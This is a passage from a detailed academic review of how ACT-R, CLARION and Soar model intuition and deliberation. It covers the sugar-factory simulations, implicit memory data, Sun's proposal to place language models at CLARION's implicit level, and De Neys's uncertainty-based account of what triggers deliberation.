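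with a random error of 1,000 tons on two trials in three, and limits of 1,000 and 12,000. If the factory made 3,000 tons last time and now has 800 workers, the equation gives 13,000 tons, which the program cuts to 12,000. Nobody tells the participants the equation, and the random error makes it very hard to discover, yet they improve.

Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen built an ACT-R model that starts with rough rules, such as hiring a few more workers when output is too low. It stores every trial as a chunk, for example "output was 3,000; workers 800; output became 12,000". On later trials it looks for a stored trial that resembles the current situation and reached the target, then copies its number of workers. The model hit the target about as often as people did, and slightly more often in the first 40 trials. A rival model by Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey fitted the data equally well. Lebiere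 and colleagues prefer their own because the rival stores only successful trials and counts near misses as successes, although participants did not know that near misses would count.

The stored trials are new symbolic knowledge, so the learning should be explicit by Lebiere and Wallach's definition. The three modellers nevertheless call it implicit, because the model stores the trials as a by-product of running the factory and has no goal of learning. They are using a different criterion, under which learning is explicit when it is intentional.

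### Taatgen's account of explicit learning

Niels Taatgen develops this second definition in *Implicit versus explicit*. He identifies implicit learning with ACT-R's learning mechanisms, which are always running, whatever the system's current goal. Explicit learning, in his account, consists of strategies that a person has picked up and uses on purpose. These strategies work by giving the automatic mechanisms something to learn from, so he writes that "in a sense, all learning is implicit learning."

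The main example in Taatgen's *Explicit Learning in ACT-R* is rehearsal. A person who silently repeats a number raises its activation on purpose, which makes the number easier to recall. If the quiz-taker thinks of her 170 once, the earlier calculation gives her a 41% chance of retrieving it ten seconds later. Repeating it every two seconds in the meantime raises that chance to 99%.

Taatgen points out that small children do not rehearse, so rehearsal cannot be a fixed part of the architecture. The same reasoning would explain why people differ much more in explicit than in implicit learning, since everyone has the mechanisms but some people have better strategies for using them.

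Psychologists have often explained the difference between implicit and explicit memory by supposing that the brain has a separate system for each. Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982) reported an influential experiment on this point in *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory*. They showed 24 people a list of 96 words for five seconds each, then tested half the words an hour later and the other half after a week. In the explicit test, people said whether each word had been on the list. In the implicit test, they filled in the missing letters of fragments such as "A _ _ A _ _ I N" (assassin). Each test also included words that had not been on the list.

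| | After 1 hour | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Said "yes" to listed words | 78% | 58% |
| Said "yes" to unlisted words | 23% | 33% |
| Completed fragments of listed words | 47% | 46% |
| Completed fragments of unlisted words | 30% | 32% |

Recognition became much worse over the week. Having seen a word still made its fragment easier to complete, by 17 percentage points after an hour and 14 after a week, and Tulving and colleagues treat this benefit as unchanged. When the recognition test came first, people tested an hour after study completed 65% of the listed words they had recognised and 63% of those they had not, so knowing whether someone had recognised a word was almost no help in predicting whether they could complete it. Tulving and colleagues were tempted to conclude that the benefit came from some other, little-understood memory system.

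To explain the result, Taatgen proposes in *Consciousness in the ACT-R architecture* that both tests use a single declarative memory but depend on different chunks. To recognise "assassin" as a word from the list, a person needs a new chunk that records having studied it there. To complete the fragment, she needs only the word itself, which she has known for years and which gained some activation when she read it. After a week the new chunk is too weak to retrieve, but the familiar word still has a slight advantage over its competitors. Because random noise affects each chunk separately, a person may also fail to retrieve the record of a word and still complete its fragment.

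Taatgen gives this explanation in words, without simulated scores, and part of it is hard to reconcile with ACT-R's own equation. For both the familiar word and the new record, one reading contributes 0.0167 to the chunk's sum after an hour and 0.0013 after a week, about a thirteenth as much. If all the earlier uses of an uncommon word add up to 0.01, reading it in the experiment would raise its activation by 0.98 after an hour but by only 0.12 after a week. The model would retain some advantage on the fragment test, as Taatgen says, but a much smaller one, whereas Tulving and colleagues found hardly any decline.

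But the flat result may not be typical. In *Direct Comparison of Two Implicit Memory Tests*, Roediger, Weldon and colleagues report that fragment completion and a similar test showed generally similar rates of forgetting, which suggests that this kind of memory does fade. Taatgen's account therefore gives a good reason why recognition should fail long before fragment completion does, but it does not explain why the implicit scores stayed steady over that week.

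### Intuition as the recall of past cases

Arithmetic is an unusual example of intuition, because everyone learns 2 + 2 = 4 as a fact. Most intuitive judgements concern situations the person has never met in exactly that form. Gary Klein and colleagues found in the 1980s that fire marshals tended to think of a single plan, run through it mentally, and either adopt it with small changes or move on to the next one. Herbert Simon concluded that intuition was "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

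Thomson and colleagues try to show how such recognition could work in ACT-R. Their model stores each decision as an instance, a chunk that records the situation, what the model did and how well it turned out. In a new situation, the model retrieves instances from similar situations and uses them to decide. A beginner has few instances and must rely on simple methods such as choosing at random. *Instance-based learning in dynamic decision making* (2003), by Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere, describes how people move from such methods to stored instances as they gain experience.

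Thomson and colleagues say the instances are useful only if the world is regular enough for the past to be a guide and the person finds out how decisions turned out. They take both conditions from Kahneman and Klein's account of expert intuition. Poker meets the first condition despite its randomness, because the odds stay the same from one game to the next.

Sometimes the model combines several instances, which its builders call blending. Suppose it is estimating a probability, and three stored instances have values of 20%, 40% and 90%. If its chances of retrieving them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blended estimate is the average weighted by those chances, 40%. More active and more similar instances have more influence, and the estimate can differ from every stored value.

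Thomson and colleagues describe a test on six tasks that resemble an intelligence analyst's work. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* (Lebiere, Pirolli and colleagues, 2013) had already reported the test in more detail. In the first three tasks, people saw events on a map, each labelled with one of four groups. They estimated the centre of each group's activity, gave the probability that each group was behind a new event, and then staked all their resources on one group. In the other three, they received information in stages and revised their probabilities using rules they had been told. For example, a group became twice as likely to be responsible if the event fell inside its territory. They could then divide their resources among the groups, and someone who put 40% on the right group scored 40 points out of 100.

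The researchers measured how evenly people spread their probabilities over the four groups, and compared this with the mathematically ideal spread. They called spreading the probabilities too evenly an anchoring bias, and concentrating them too much a confirmation bias. On this measure, the model's scores accounted for 64.5% of the variation in the scores of 45 employees of the research organisation MITRE. The same model, unchanged, accounted for 59.1% of the variation in the scores of 103 students at Penn State University, and predicted the presence and degree of the biases on every trial of the first three tasks. The second comparison is more impressive because the modellers could not have adjusted anything to suit the new data.

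The model makes some of its errors because it relies on recall where a person might calculate. To double a probability, it blends stored examples, each with a starting probability, a factor and a result. Blending pulls estimates towards the middle, so the model raises probabilities too little over much of the range.

It is harder to say how much of this is intuition. The modellers supplied the stored examples and added a strategy to stop the most recent events from influencing the estimated centres too much. The last three tasks were also not obviously intuitive, since people knew the rules and could have done the arithmetic. Thomson and colleagues accept that every ACT-R model mixes intuitive and deliberate processes. They treat retrieving an instance as automatic, and what the system does with it next, such as checking it or imagining a different outcome, as deliberate. On this view, when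 a fire marshal thinks of a plan and then runs through it in his head, the first step is automatic and the second is deliberate.

### One spectrum or two types

Conway-Smith and West draw a stronger conclusion from the single-system account. They start from the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of the parts that ACT-R, Soar and similar architectures share: working memory, perception, action, declarative memory and procedural memory. They argue that the properties of System 1 and System 2 form a spectrum, for four reasons:

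1. Both systems depend on procedural memory. A person reasoning from explicit facts still needs rules to retrieve the facts and act on them.
2. Their characteristics are often mixed. Someone who reasons carefully towards a goal must want to reach it, so emotion plays a part in deliberate thought.
3. Both need working memory, because rules respond to the contents of buffers.
4. Both can take effort. A tired student at a conference may feel nervous, notice her fatigue and struggle to stay awake without putting any of this into words.

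The first two reasons barely weaken Evans and Stanovich's theory, because two types of processing can share a set of rules, and emotion is not part of the definition of either type.

The third reason is a more direct challenge, since Evans and Stanovich say that Type 1 processing does not require working memory. But the two sides use the term differently. For Conway-Smith and West, any information that triggers a rule is in working memory, if only for a twentieth of a second. Evans and Stanovich mean a limited store that a second task can fill up, and 2 + 2 hardly uses it. Conway-Smith and West also mention an exception to the third reason in a companion paper, *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition* (2023). The Common Model allows perception to trigger some actions directly, and these links are important in matching brain data.

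The fourth reason depends on what effort is, and Conway-Smith and West admit that neither the Common Model nor dual-system theory defines it clearly. They suggest the number of rule firings as one possible measure. By that measure, 17 × 16 takes eight times as much effort as 2 + 2, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that there is little evidence that System 2 requires more effort than System 1. The example of the sleepy student still shows that some effort involves no explicit reasoning. The companion paper also describes System 2 as a higher level built on top of System 1, which differs from the spectrum view.

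Other critics had attacked the division of thinking into two kinds without relying on an architecture. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories were conceptually unclear and lacked adequate evidence. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected to sorting processes into two types, one unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and the other conscious, intentional, controllable and inefficient. They argued that nobody had shown that these features go together and that many processes mix them. For example, a practised typist intends to write a word but doesn't think about the keys.

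Evans, Stanovich, Gordon Pennycook and others replied the same year that they did not hold the theory the critics were attacking, since they counted most of these features only as typical correlates. That answers the objection about mixed cases, but it also makes the theory less informative, because knowing that a process is Type 1 no longer guarantees that it is fast or unconscious. The remaining dispute is whether thinking that depends on working memory differs in kind from thinking that does not.

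Conway-Smith and West's argument cannot settle that dispute, because their first and third reasons come from the design of the Common Model. A theorist who began with two separate levels, as Sun did in CLARION, would just as surely conclude that the mind has two systems. Conway-Smith and West report no experiments of their own, but they cite brain-imaging work by Andrea Stocco and colleagues that supports the Common Model's arrangement of modules across a range of tasks. If that arrangement is right, intuitive and deliberate thinking share rules and buffers, but the difference between them could still be sharp.

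The models of people performing a task are better evidence for one system. A single ACT-R program reproduced most of the change from 35-second to seven-second answers in the sports experiment, so those data don't require a second system, though people might still have one. A more informative experiment would vary how many partial results people have to keep in mind while they also remember something else, such as a list of digits. If remembering the digits impaired performance by about the same additional amount with each added partial result, intuition and deliberation would seem to differ in degree. A large jump in impairment between no partial results and one would favour two types of thinking, even if the same rules and buffers produced both.

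## Intuition and deliberation as two separate levels: CLARION

Ron Sun designed CLARION on the assumption that intuition and deliberation are different processes that use different kinds of knowledge. It models intuition with neural networks and deliberation with explicit rules, and both often work on the same problem at the same time. Someone who has run the imaginary sugar factory for an hour might have both a feel for how many workers to hire and a rule for working it out, and the two might give different answers.

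### Two levels in each subsystem

CLARION has four subsystems. One chooses actions, one stores facts and reasons with them, one supplies motives, and a metacognitive one regulates the others. Each subsystem has a bottom level of neural networks, which Sun identifies with implicit processes, and a top level of symbols and rules, which he identifies with explicit ones.

Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, explain why implicit knowledge is paired with networks and explicit knowledge with rules. The units inside a trained network help to produce the right answer, but a single unit usually doesn't stand for anything we could name. Similarly, people can often do something without being able to say how. Each part of a rule has a clear meaning, so a person who uses the rule can state it. Slusarz and Sun accept that a system can get at a network's knowledge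 indirectly, so "implicit" here means hard to access rather than inaccessible.

The levels share some of their content. In an example from Wilson, Lynch and colleagues' tutorial, *The CLARION Cognitive Architecture*, a table is a single node at the top level, linked to bottom-level nodes for its features, such as being large, white and four-legged. The top level also contains numbers, since each rule has a base-level activation, an idea taken from ACT-R.

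### How the action subsystem decides

In the sugar factory, both levels of the action subsystem receive the current state, which includes the factory's recent outputs and workforces. The network gives every action a value, Q, which estimates how good that action is in that state. The top level finds which rules fit the state and which actions they recommend. CLARION then combines the values with the recommendations, acts, and learns from the result.

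The network learns by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Suppose it takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state y. Its estimate should then change by

ΔQ(x, a) = α[r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, max Q(y, b) is the value of the best action available in the new state, and γ (gamma) discounts that value because it lies in the future. The estimate rises if the outcome was better than expected. In the factory the reward comes at once, so Slusarz and Sun drop the middle term and use α[r − Q(x, a)]. The reward is 1 if the output is within 1,000 tons of the target and 0 otherwise. Adjusting the network's connections to reduce the error also changes its estimates for similar states.

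CLARION can combine the levels by giving each action a weighted sum:

v = w₁ × l + w₂ × q

In this formula, l is 1 if a rule recommends the action and 0 if none does, and q is the network's value for the action. Slusarz and Sun usually set w₁ to 0.2 and w₂ to 0.8. CLARION then chooses between actions with the formula that ACT-R uses to choose between rules, with v in place of utility. Slusarz and Sun set the noise constant, t, to 0.01, so chance has little effect on the choice.

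Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory has just made 3,000. The task's equation gives an output of 9,000 tons for 600 workers and 11,000 for 700. Random error sometimes reduces the 11,000 to 10,000, which counts as a hit. After some early hits like this, the network favors 700 workers, but a rule calls for 600.

| Workers | Network value (q) | Rule (l) | Combined value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|
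| 700 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 600 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.44 |

If the other options have much lower values, CLARION chooses 600 about 98% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reward then raises the network's value for 600 from 0.30 to about 0.37. After four such successes, the value would be 0.54, enough for the network to favor 600 without the rule. Following an explicit rule can therefore train an intuition. But if the network had valued 700 at 0.60, the combined value would have been higher for 700 (0.48) than for 600 (0.44), despite the rule. With these weights, the action recommended by a rule gets the higher combined value only if the network values the other action less than 0.25 above it.

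CLARION can also choose one level at random and follow it alone, with the odds proportional to each level's past success rate. If the network has been right 60% of the time and the rules 30%, CLARION would follow the network on two trials in three, on average.

### How a success becomes a rule

Sun calls learning "bottom-up" when the skill comes before the explicit knowledge. If the network picks an action that turns out well and no rule yet covers the case, CLARION creates a rule to take that action in that state. When rewards may come later, an action counts as turning out well if r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) is above a threshold, meaning that the result is sufficiently better than expected.

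A new rule is usually too narrow. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a task in which an X appears in one of four positions and the person presses the matching key. Suppose the positions repeat the sequence 1 2 3 2 3 4. The first rule might be "after 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, press 4". CLARION counts the successes (P) and failures (N) of the rule and of slightly wider and narrower versions. It compares any two conditions, A and B, by their information gain:

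IG(A, B) = log₂[(P_A + 1)/(P_A + N_A + 2)] − log₂[(P_B + 1)/(P_B + N_B + 2)]

A positive result means A has the better record. After a success, CLARION widens the rule if the rule clearly beats pressing 4 every time and a wider version does at least as well. After a failure, it narrows the rule if the rule lacks that clear advantage and a narrower version does better.

Suppose the first rule has been right six times out of six, which makes its fraction 7/8. In this sequence, "2, 3, 2, 3" always follows a 1, so a rule without the initial 1 has the same record. The information gain from dropping the 1 is 0, and CLARION can adopt the shorter rule. "After 2, 3, press 4" is too short, because "2, 3" leads to 2 as often as to 4. With six successes and six failures, its fraction is 7/14, and its information gain over the first rule is −0.81. CLARION might still adopt it early on, after a lucky run,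 and narrow it again later.

Rules can also come from a teacher, or from a list of candidates that CLARION tests one family at a time. The factory simulations use only these two sources, so they do not test whether people extract rules from their own intuitions.

### The sugar factory and the computer "person"

In *The Interaction of the Explicit and the Implicit in Skill Learning*, Sun, Slusarz and Terry (2005) object that researchers tend to study implicit and explicit learning separately. They argue for a single model of both that can show the synergy between them. Slusarz and Sun had already applied such a model to two published experiments.

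In the first, which Stanley and colleagues published in 1989, some people ran the sugar factory. Others dealt with a computer "person", choosing how friendly to be on a 12-level scale from "very rude" to "loving" and trying to keep the "person" at "very friendly". The same hidden equation governed both tasks. Everyone had 200 trials in blocks of ten. One group only practised, and another also put their thinking into words after each block. A third group saw 12 correct examples. The experimenters told a fourth group to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. The table shows the average number of hits in ten trials.

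| | Factory: people | Factory: model | "Person": people | "Person": model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only practised | 1.97 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 2.61 |
| Explained their thinking | 2.57 | 2.95 | 3.75 | 4.19 |
| Saw correct examples | 4.63 | 4.09 | 5.33 | 5.43 |
| Knew the halfway rule | 4.00 | 4.07 | 5.91 | 5.07 |

Explaining helped both people and the model, and instruction helped them more. In the "person" task, however, the model gained 1.6 hits from explaining while people gained 0.9. The model also did best with the examples in that task, while people did best with the rule.

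The halfway rule is almost a complete solution, because under the hidden equation a workforce halfway between the previous output and the target produces the target. Someone who always followed the rule would hit the factory target about eight times in ten, missing only when the halfway point fell between two levels. People who had been given the rule hit it half as often, presumably because they applied the rule inconsistently. It is less clear why the model did so badly. An untrained network assigns about equal values to all actions, so the rule's 0.2 should determine most early choices unless other candidate rules favor different actions. Slusarz and Sun do not discuss this, and without an explanation the close match in the factory (4.07 against 4.00) is hard to interpret.

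They simulated the effect of explaining by raising the threshold below which the model deletes a rule, from 0.15 to 0.35, so the model discards poor rules sooner and tries more new ones. They kept most other settings fixed, which makes the match with people's results more impressive. But they assumed that talking makes people test more rules. The simulation shows only that testing more rules could produce a benefit like the one people got.

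The model also started with a list of four families of rules to test, which the participants did not have. Slusarz and Sun chose these families to suit the experiments. One was "output = a × workers + c × previous output", where a could be 1 or 2 and c could be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The true equation is one of the eight rules in that family.

In the second experiment, which Berry and Broadbent published in 1988, searching for a rule sometimes made people perform worse. The computer "person" responded two levels below the participant's friendliness, give or take one level. In the easy version, the response depended on the participant's latest action, and in the hard version, on the action before that. After 20 trials, the experimenters told half the participants to look for the pattern. Over the next 20 trials, these people did better than the others in the easy version and worse in the hard one.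 Once they learned which of their actions mattered, they did better than the others in both versions.

CLARION offers a good explanation of why searching can hurt. To simulate it, Slusarz and Sun raised the deletion threshold and gave each level a weight of 0.5. Network values lie between 0 and 1, so with equal weights an action that a rule recommends always beats one that no rule recommends, however strongly the network prefers the latter. The model first tests rules about the latest action. In the easy version the correct rule is among them, but in the hard version they are all wrong, and they override what the network has learned. However, the model's scores after the instruction to search differed only slightly, though in the same directions as people's. Slusarz and Sun report significant differences only after the model had been told which action mattered.

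### What would tell two levels from one system

The ACT-R model of Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen also performed about as well as people on the sugar factory task, using stored trials, so success on the task cannot show that people have two levels. The two architectures differ more clearly on what a person has in mind when choosing. The ACT-R model retrieves a past trial into a buffer, whose contents people can normally report, whereas CLARION's network can favor 600 workers without retrieving any past trial.

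An experimenter could stop people just after a choice and ask them to pick out the relevant past trial from several invented ones. If people who ran the factory well could not identify the trial, that would be strong evidence against ACT-R's stored-trial model. If only people who could identify it ran the factory well, CLARION's network would hardly be needed to explain their performance.

ACT-R's defenders could replace the stored trials with rules such as "if output was 3,000, hire 600". The utilities of these rules rise with reward, and people cannot report them. But ACT-R would then, like CLARION, use two kinds of knowledge, reportable facts and unreportable rules. The remaining difference would be that ACT-R's separate rules do not generalise between similar situations by themselves, as CLARION's network does.

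The same flexibility makes it hard to draw conclusions from experiments with a second task. Wilson and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Curran and Keele in which people responded to a repeating sequence of positions. Some knew the sequence from the start, some became more aware of it than others, and these groups performed differently. The differences disappeared when everyone also had to do a second task. CLARION can account for this if the second task suppresses the rules and leaves the networks, which had learned about equally well in all the groups. In ACT-R, the second task could occupy the buffers people need to recall the sequence, leaving only well-practised rules.

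*The Relation Between Implicit and Explicit Learning* also studied motor sequences and, as its subtitle puts it, found "evidence for parallel development" of the two kinds of knowledge. *Dual Learning Processes in Interactive Skill Acquisition* (2008) used a second task to separate the encoding of facts from slow reinforcement learning. People used both during training, but either could dominate their choice of response, depending on how much attention they had. This is good evidence that people learn in two ways, but it does not favour CLARION over ACT-R, which also includes both processes.

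A better test would use CLARION's weighted sum. A vague rule and a weak habit that favour the same action can together defeat a third option that would beat either alone. In ACT-R only one rule fires per cycle, so recalling a fact and following a habit compete to be selected. If each is right about half the time on a certain kind of problem, alternating between them will also be right about half the time. If people did reliably better with both, that would be evidence for CLARION, provided its builders ruled out the model's other option, which is to follow one level at a time. The experiments that Slusarz and Sun simulated cannot settle this, because no group had the rule without also practising the task.

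CLARION's division also differs from the one Evans and Stanovich draw between Type 1 and Type 2 processing. CLARION's bottom-level networks have the contents of working memory among their inputs and can also store items there, so implicit processing may depend on working memory. Evidence that only some thinking needs working memory would support two types of thinking, but it would not show that neural networks perform one type and rules the other.

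In *A Call for Unification of Dual- and Single-Process Accounts in Cognitive Models*, Larue and Juvina (2016) propose a compromise between the two architectures. They keep ACT-R as the single system and add the cognitive decoupling that Evans and Stanovich ascribe to Type 2 processing. They use it to explain "slow intuition", which is puzzling if intuition is defined by its speed. If they are right, deliberation could differ in kind from intuition without having a level of its own. Their three-page article sets out the idea but does not test it against CLARION. *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, a review of the wider debate, concludes that there is "currently no good evidence" that would decide it.

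### Language models as the implicit level

The network that ran the sugar factory had 168 input units, 40 hidden units and 12 output units, with about 7,200 connections, and contained knowledge only about the factory. Sun now considers such networks much too small to hold a person's implicit knowledge. Sun (2024) argues in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* that large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, correspond well to human intuition. He says both work by association and similarity, pick up statistical patterns from repeated experience, and often fail to follow rules strictly.

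He supports the comparison with other researchers' experiments. Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2022 that a language model reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable, as people do in experiments on belief bias. Trott and colleagues reported in 2023 that a model correctly predicted other people's false beliefs 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for human participants. These results show that language models and people make some of the same errors. However, the argument that belief bias is intuitive in people relies on how they reason under time pressure and memory load, and similar answers from a language model do not provide that evidence.

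Sun rejects the objection that a model might behave intuitively without having intuition, arguing that a system without intuition could not produce a broad range of intuitive behaviour. He compares this to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Sun says the man would be too slow to pass for a Chinese speaker, and that if billions of people did the job quickly enough, the group as a whole would understand Chinese. Searle's supporters deny that the group would understand, so the reply will convince only those who already agree with Sun.

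Sun also argues that language models lack rigorous, rule-governed reasoning, so a mind needs a symbolic level as well. The studies he cites date from 2021 to 2024, and he left open whether larger models would overcome the problem. *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (Sun, 2025) considers newer models such as DeepSeek R1, which perform very well on complex mathematical problems. Sun answers that intuition can also become good at such problems with training, as when a chess master sees a strong move before analysing the position. The comparison doesn't fit well, because models like R1 write out many intermediate steps and use the earlier ones in the later ones, which is more like deliberately working out 17 × 16 than recalling the answer to 2 + 2.

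Sun would keep the symbolic level even if language models could perform all its functions, partly because explicit rules make a system easier to understand and control. This is a sensible engineering reason, but not evidence about how people think.

The 2025 paper describes a version of CLARION with language models at the bottom level. The top level sends them prompts in ordinary language and receives answers in the same form. In Sun's example, someone asks an agent for a knife in an unfamiliar house. The action subsystem has no rule about where the knives are, and its language model suggests thinking about the problem. The reasoning subsystem has no relevant rule either, but its language model suggests trying the kitchen. This suggestion goes into working memory, and the action subsystem decides to go to the kitchen. After the agent delivers the knife, a reward trains the language model,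 and CLARION extracts rules from what the model has learned.

Sun provides worked examples and a partial specification of this system, but reports no results from running it and doesn't compare it with people. He counts the earlier testing of CLARION against human data as an advantage of the new version. But those tests used small networks whose connection weights started near zero and which learned the task from scratch. A language model starts with a huge amount of knowledge, and its training data may even include descriptions of the sugar factory task. To show that the new version still models people, someone would have to run it on the same tasks and check that it learns as slowly as people do, and that searching for a rule hurts its performance in the same cases where it hurt theirs.

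## What triggers the move from intuition to deliberation

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. Someone who first thinks of 10 cents and then works out that the answer is 5 must have started to doubt the first answer before knowing the right one.

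De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, asks what triggers deliberation. The trigger is easy to explain when no answer comes to mind and a person has to work it out, as with 17 × 16, or when someone tells her that her answer is wrong. It is harder to explain when an intuitive answer arrives promptly and nobody is there to correct it. De Neys points out that this case needs explaining whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind or only in degree, so it is a problem for both ACT-R and CLARION.

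### Why the usual explanations are circular

In the most common account, which Evans and Stanovich share, intuition supplies an answer first and deliberation may then correct it. The usual explanation is that deliberation monitors intuition and intervenes when their answers differ. But in the bat-and-ball problem, deliberation has to work out "5 cents" before its answer can differ from the intuitive "10 cents", which means it started before there was a difference to trigger it.

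According to Gronchi and Perini, De Neys and Tamara Glumicic tried to avoid this problem in 2008 by dividing deliberation into a shallow monitoring process that is always active and a deeper one that starts only when needed. De Neys now rejects the idea. He argues that if the shallow process can find the right answer, people don't need the deeper one to find it, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the intuitive answer. He makes the same objection to theories that assign monitoring to a third system, since that system would also need both answers.

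This argument doesn't account for the fact that people can sometimes detect a mistake without knowing the right answer. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 gives $1.20, which rules out 10 cents but doesn't show that the answer is 5 cents. An easy check like this could start deliberation without circularity. But if people always checked, few would settle on 10 cents, so a theory would still have to explain when they check.

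In other theories, intuition and deliberation both run from the start, so nothing has to trigger deliberation. De Neys objects that this would waste effort on problems like 2 + 2, and that the fast answer would have to wait for the slow one before the two could be compared. The objection applies to some extent to CLARION's weighted sum, which needs a recommendation from both levels, although matching a simple rule may take very little time.

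Another possibility is that people never start deliberating on their own once they have an intuitive answer. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it explains only the people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, not those who reach 5 cents without help.

### Fast answers that are already right

The circular explanations all assume that only deliberation can produce the correct answer to problems like the bat and ball. Psychologists test this assumption with the two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. People give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer.

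Experimenters limit deliberation during the first answer by imposing a deadline and a memory task. In *Adieu Bias*, for example, people saw four dots in a grid of nine squares and had to remember the pattern. They then had three seconds to answer a problem that set statistical information against a stereotype, and then picked out the dot pattern from four options. They repeated this procedure for each problem.

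Bago and De Neys (2017) and several later studies found that people who finish with the right answer had often given it from the start. If deliberation usually corrected intuition, most of them would have begun with a wrong answer. According to De Neys, starting with the right answer is the typical pattern in reasoning problems, moral dilemmas and decisions about sharing money, and changing from a wrong answer to a right one is rare. *Reasoning and cognitive control, fast and slow* extended the finding to simpler tasks, including the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour.

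In other experiments, people give only one answer per problem, and researchers compare those who can deliberate freely with those who cannot. In a large 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, which De Neys cites, restricting deliberation lowered accuracy on a range of such problems from 62% to 52%. Deliberation therefore helps, but most correct answers do not seem to depend on it.

People who answer wrongly often still show some sensitivity to the right answer. They tend to be slower and less confident than on a control problem in which intuition and logic agree, even when a deadline and a memory task limit deliberation. In one of Bago and De Neys's later studies, people who gave the right answer quickly often struggled to justify it, but could usually do so after deliberating.

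A deadline cannot fully rule out deliberation. An ACT-R model can fire 20 rules in a second, so even a small part of the three seconds would allow a short calculation. But the experimenters chose three seconds because people needed that long to read the problem and click on an answer. The dot pattern also takes up some of the memory a calculation would need. De Neys reports that stricter deadlines and heavier memory tasks usually leave the results unchanged. But he concedes that no agreed amount of time or load separates intuition from deliberation, so a defender of the older view can always say that the limits were too lenient.

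### Uncertainty as the trigger

De Neys concludes that intuition can suggest more than one answer to the same problem, and he uses this to explain how deliberation starts. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1. A person's uncertainty, U, depends on how close the two strengths are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

In De Neys's model, deliberation begins when uncertainty (U) rises above a threshold and ends when U falls below it again. De Neys treats the comparison of U with the threshold as an automatic part of intuition, so it requires no deliberation.

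One of his examples offers a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two trays. The small tray has one red marble out of ten, and the large tray has nine out of a hundred. The small tray gives the better chance (10% against 9%), but many people prefer the large one because it contains more red marbles. Suppose a person's threshold is 0.7 and her two intuitions have the strengths in the first row of the table.

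| | "Large tray" | "Small tray" | U | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the problem | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | starts |
| She looks for a reason to choose the large tray and finds none | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | continues |
| She suppresses the first intuition | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | stops |

She chooses the small tray. In the second row, thinking has made her less certain, which De Neys explicitly allows. Another person might have an equally strong intuition about the large tray but a weaker one (0.3) about the small tray. His uncertainty would be 0.5, so he would choose the large tray without deliberating, perhaps with a slight doubt.

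The account also covers problems that prompt a single intuition or none. With one intuition of strength 0.2, the uncertainty is 0.8. When a problem such as 17 × 16 prompts no intuition, the uncertainty is 1, so people deliberate. This fits an older idea in metacognition research that each intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness and that people think further when the feeling is weak. ACT-R modellers can derive a comparable measure of confidence from the activation of memories.

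De Neys presents the formula as a first attempt. Two intuitions of strength 0.1 produce as much uncertainty (U) as two of strength 0.9, although a conflict between two weak intuitions hardly seems worth much effort. He suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which would give 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But this would create a worse problem when no intuition comes to mind. Both strengths would be zero, making the revised U zero too, so a person faced with 17 × 16 would never start to calculate.

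The theory avoids the circle only by assuming that the competing answer is already available. People supposedly acquire correct intuitions through practice, much as ACT-R compiles a sequence of steps into one rule. For example, years of working with fractions could let someone see at a glance that the small tray has better odds. De Neys admits there is little direct evidence for this. The theory also implies that someone with a strong intuition for 10 cents and no competing intuition will not doubt her answer, so nothing will prompt her to deliberate, even though she is the person who most needs to.

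Uncertainty may not be the only trigger. Pennycook (2023), in *Deliberation is (probably) triggered and sustained by multiple mechanisms*, argues that people sometimes deliberate even when they feel little uncertainty. Cortial, Prado and Caparos, in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning*, give emotion a role in starting deliberation.

### Failing to choose, and meeting an objection

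Programmers must define the trigger, because a program has to detect a specific condition before it switches to deliberation. Soar, LIDA and SOFAI each detect a different condition.

| | Input | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | the actions its rules have proposed | can it select one and carry it out? | if not, it opens a substate |
| LIDA | a proposed action | does an objection arise within a set time? | if so, it considers the matter further |
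| SOFAI | a fast solver's answer, with its confidence and past record | is the answer good enough, given the cost of more work? | if not, it calls a slow solver |

Soar's rules propose actions, called operators, and compare them in parallel before the system selects one. Laird explains that Soar reaches an impasse when it cannot select and apply an operator. It then automatically creates a substate, a structure in working memory that records the reason for the impasse and links to the original problem. Rules can respond to the substate by planning, breaking the task into parts or considering another point of view. Once they resolve the impasse, Soar removes the substate.

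Given 2 + 2, a Soar model might have a rule that proposes saying "4", so it would say that. Given 17 × 16, it might have no rule that proposes an answer. It would then work out the partial products in a substate, return 272 and continue. This trigger isn't circular, because the system doesn't have to deliberate about the problem to detect that it can't choose an action.

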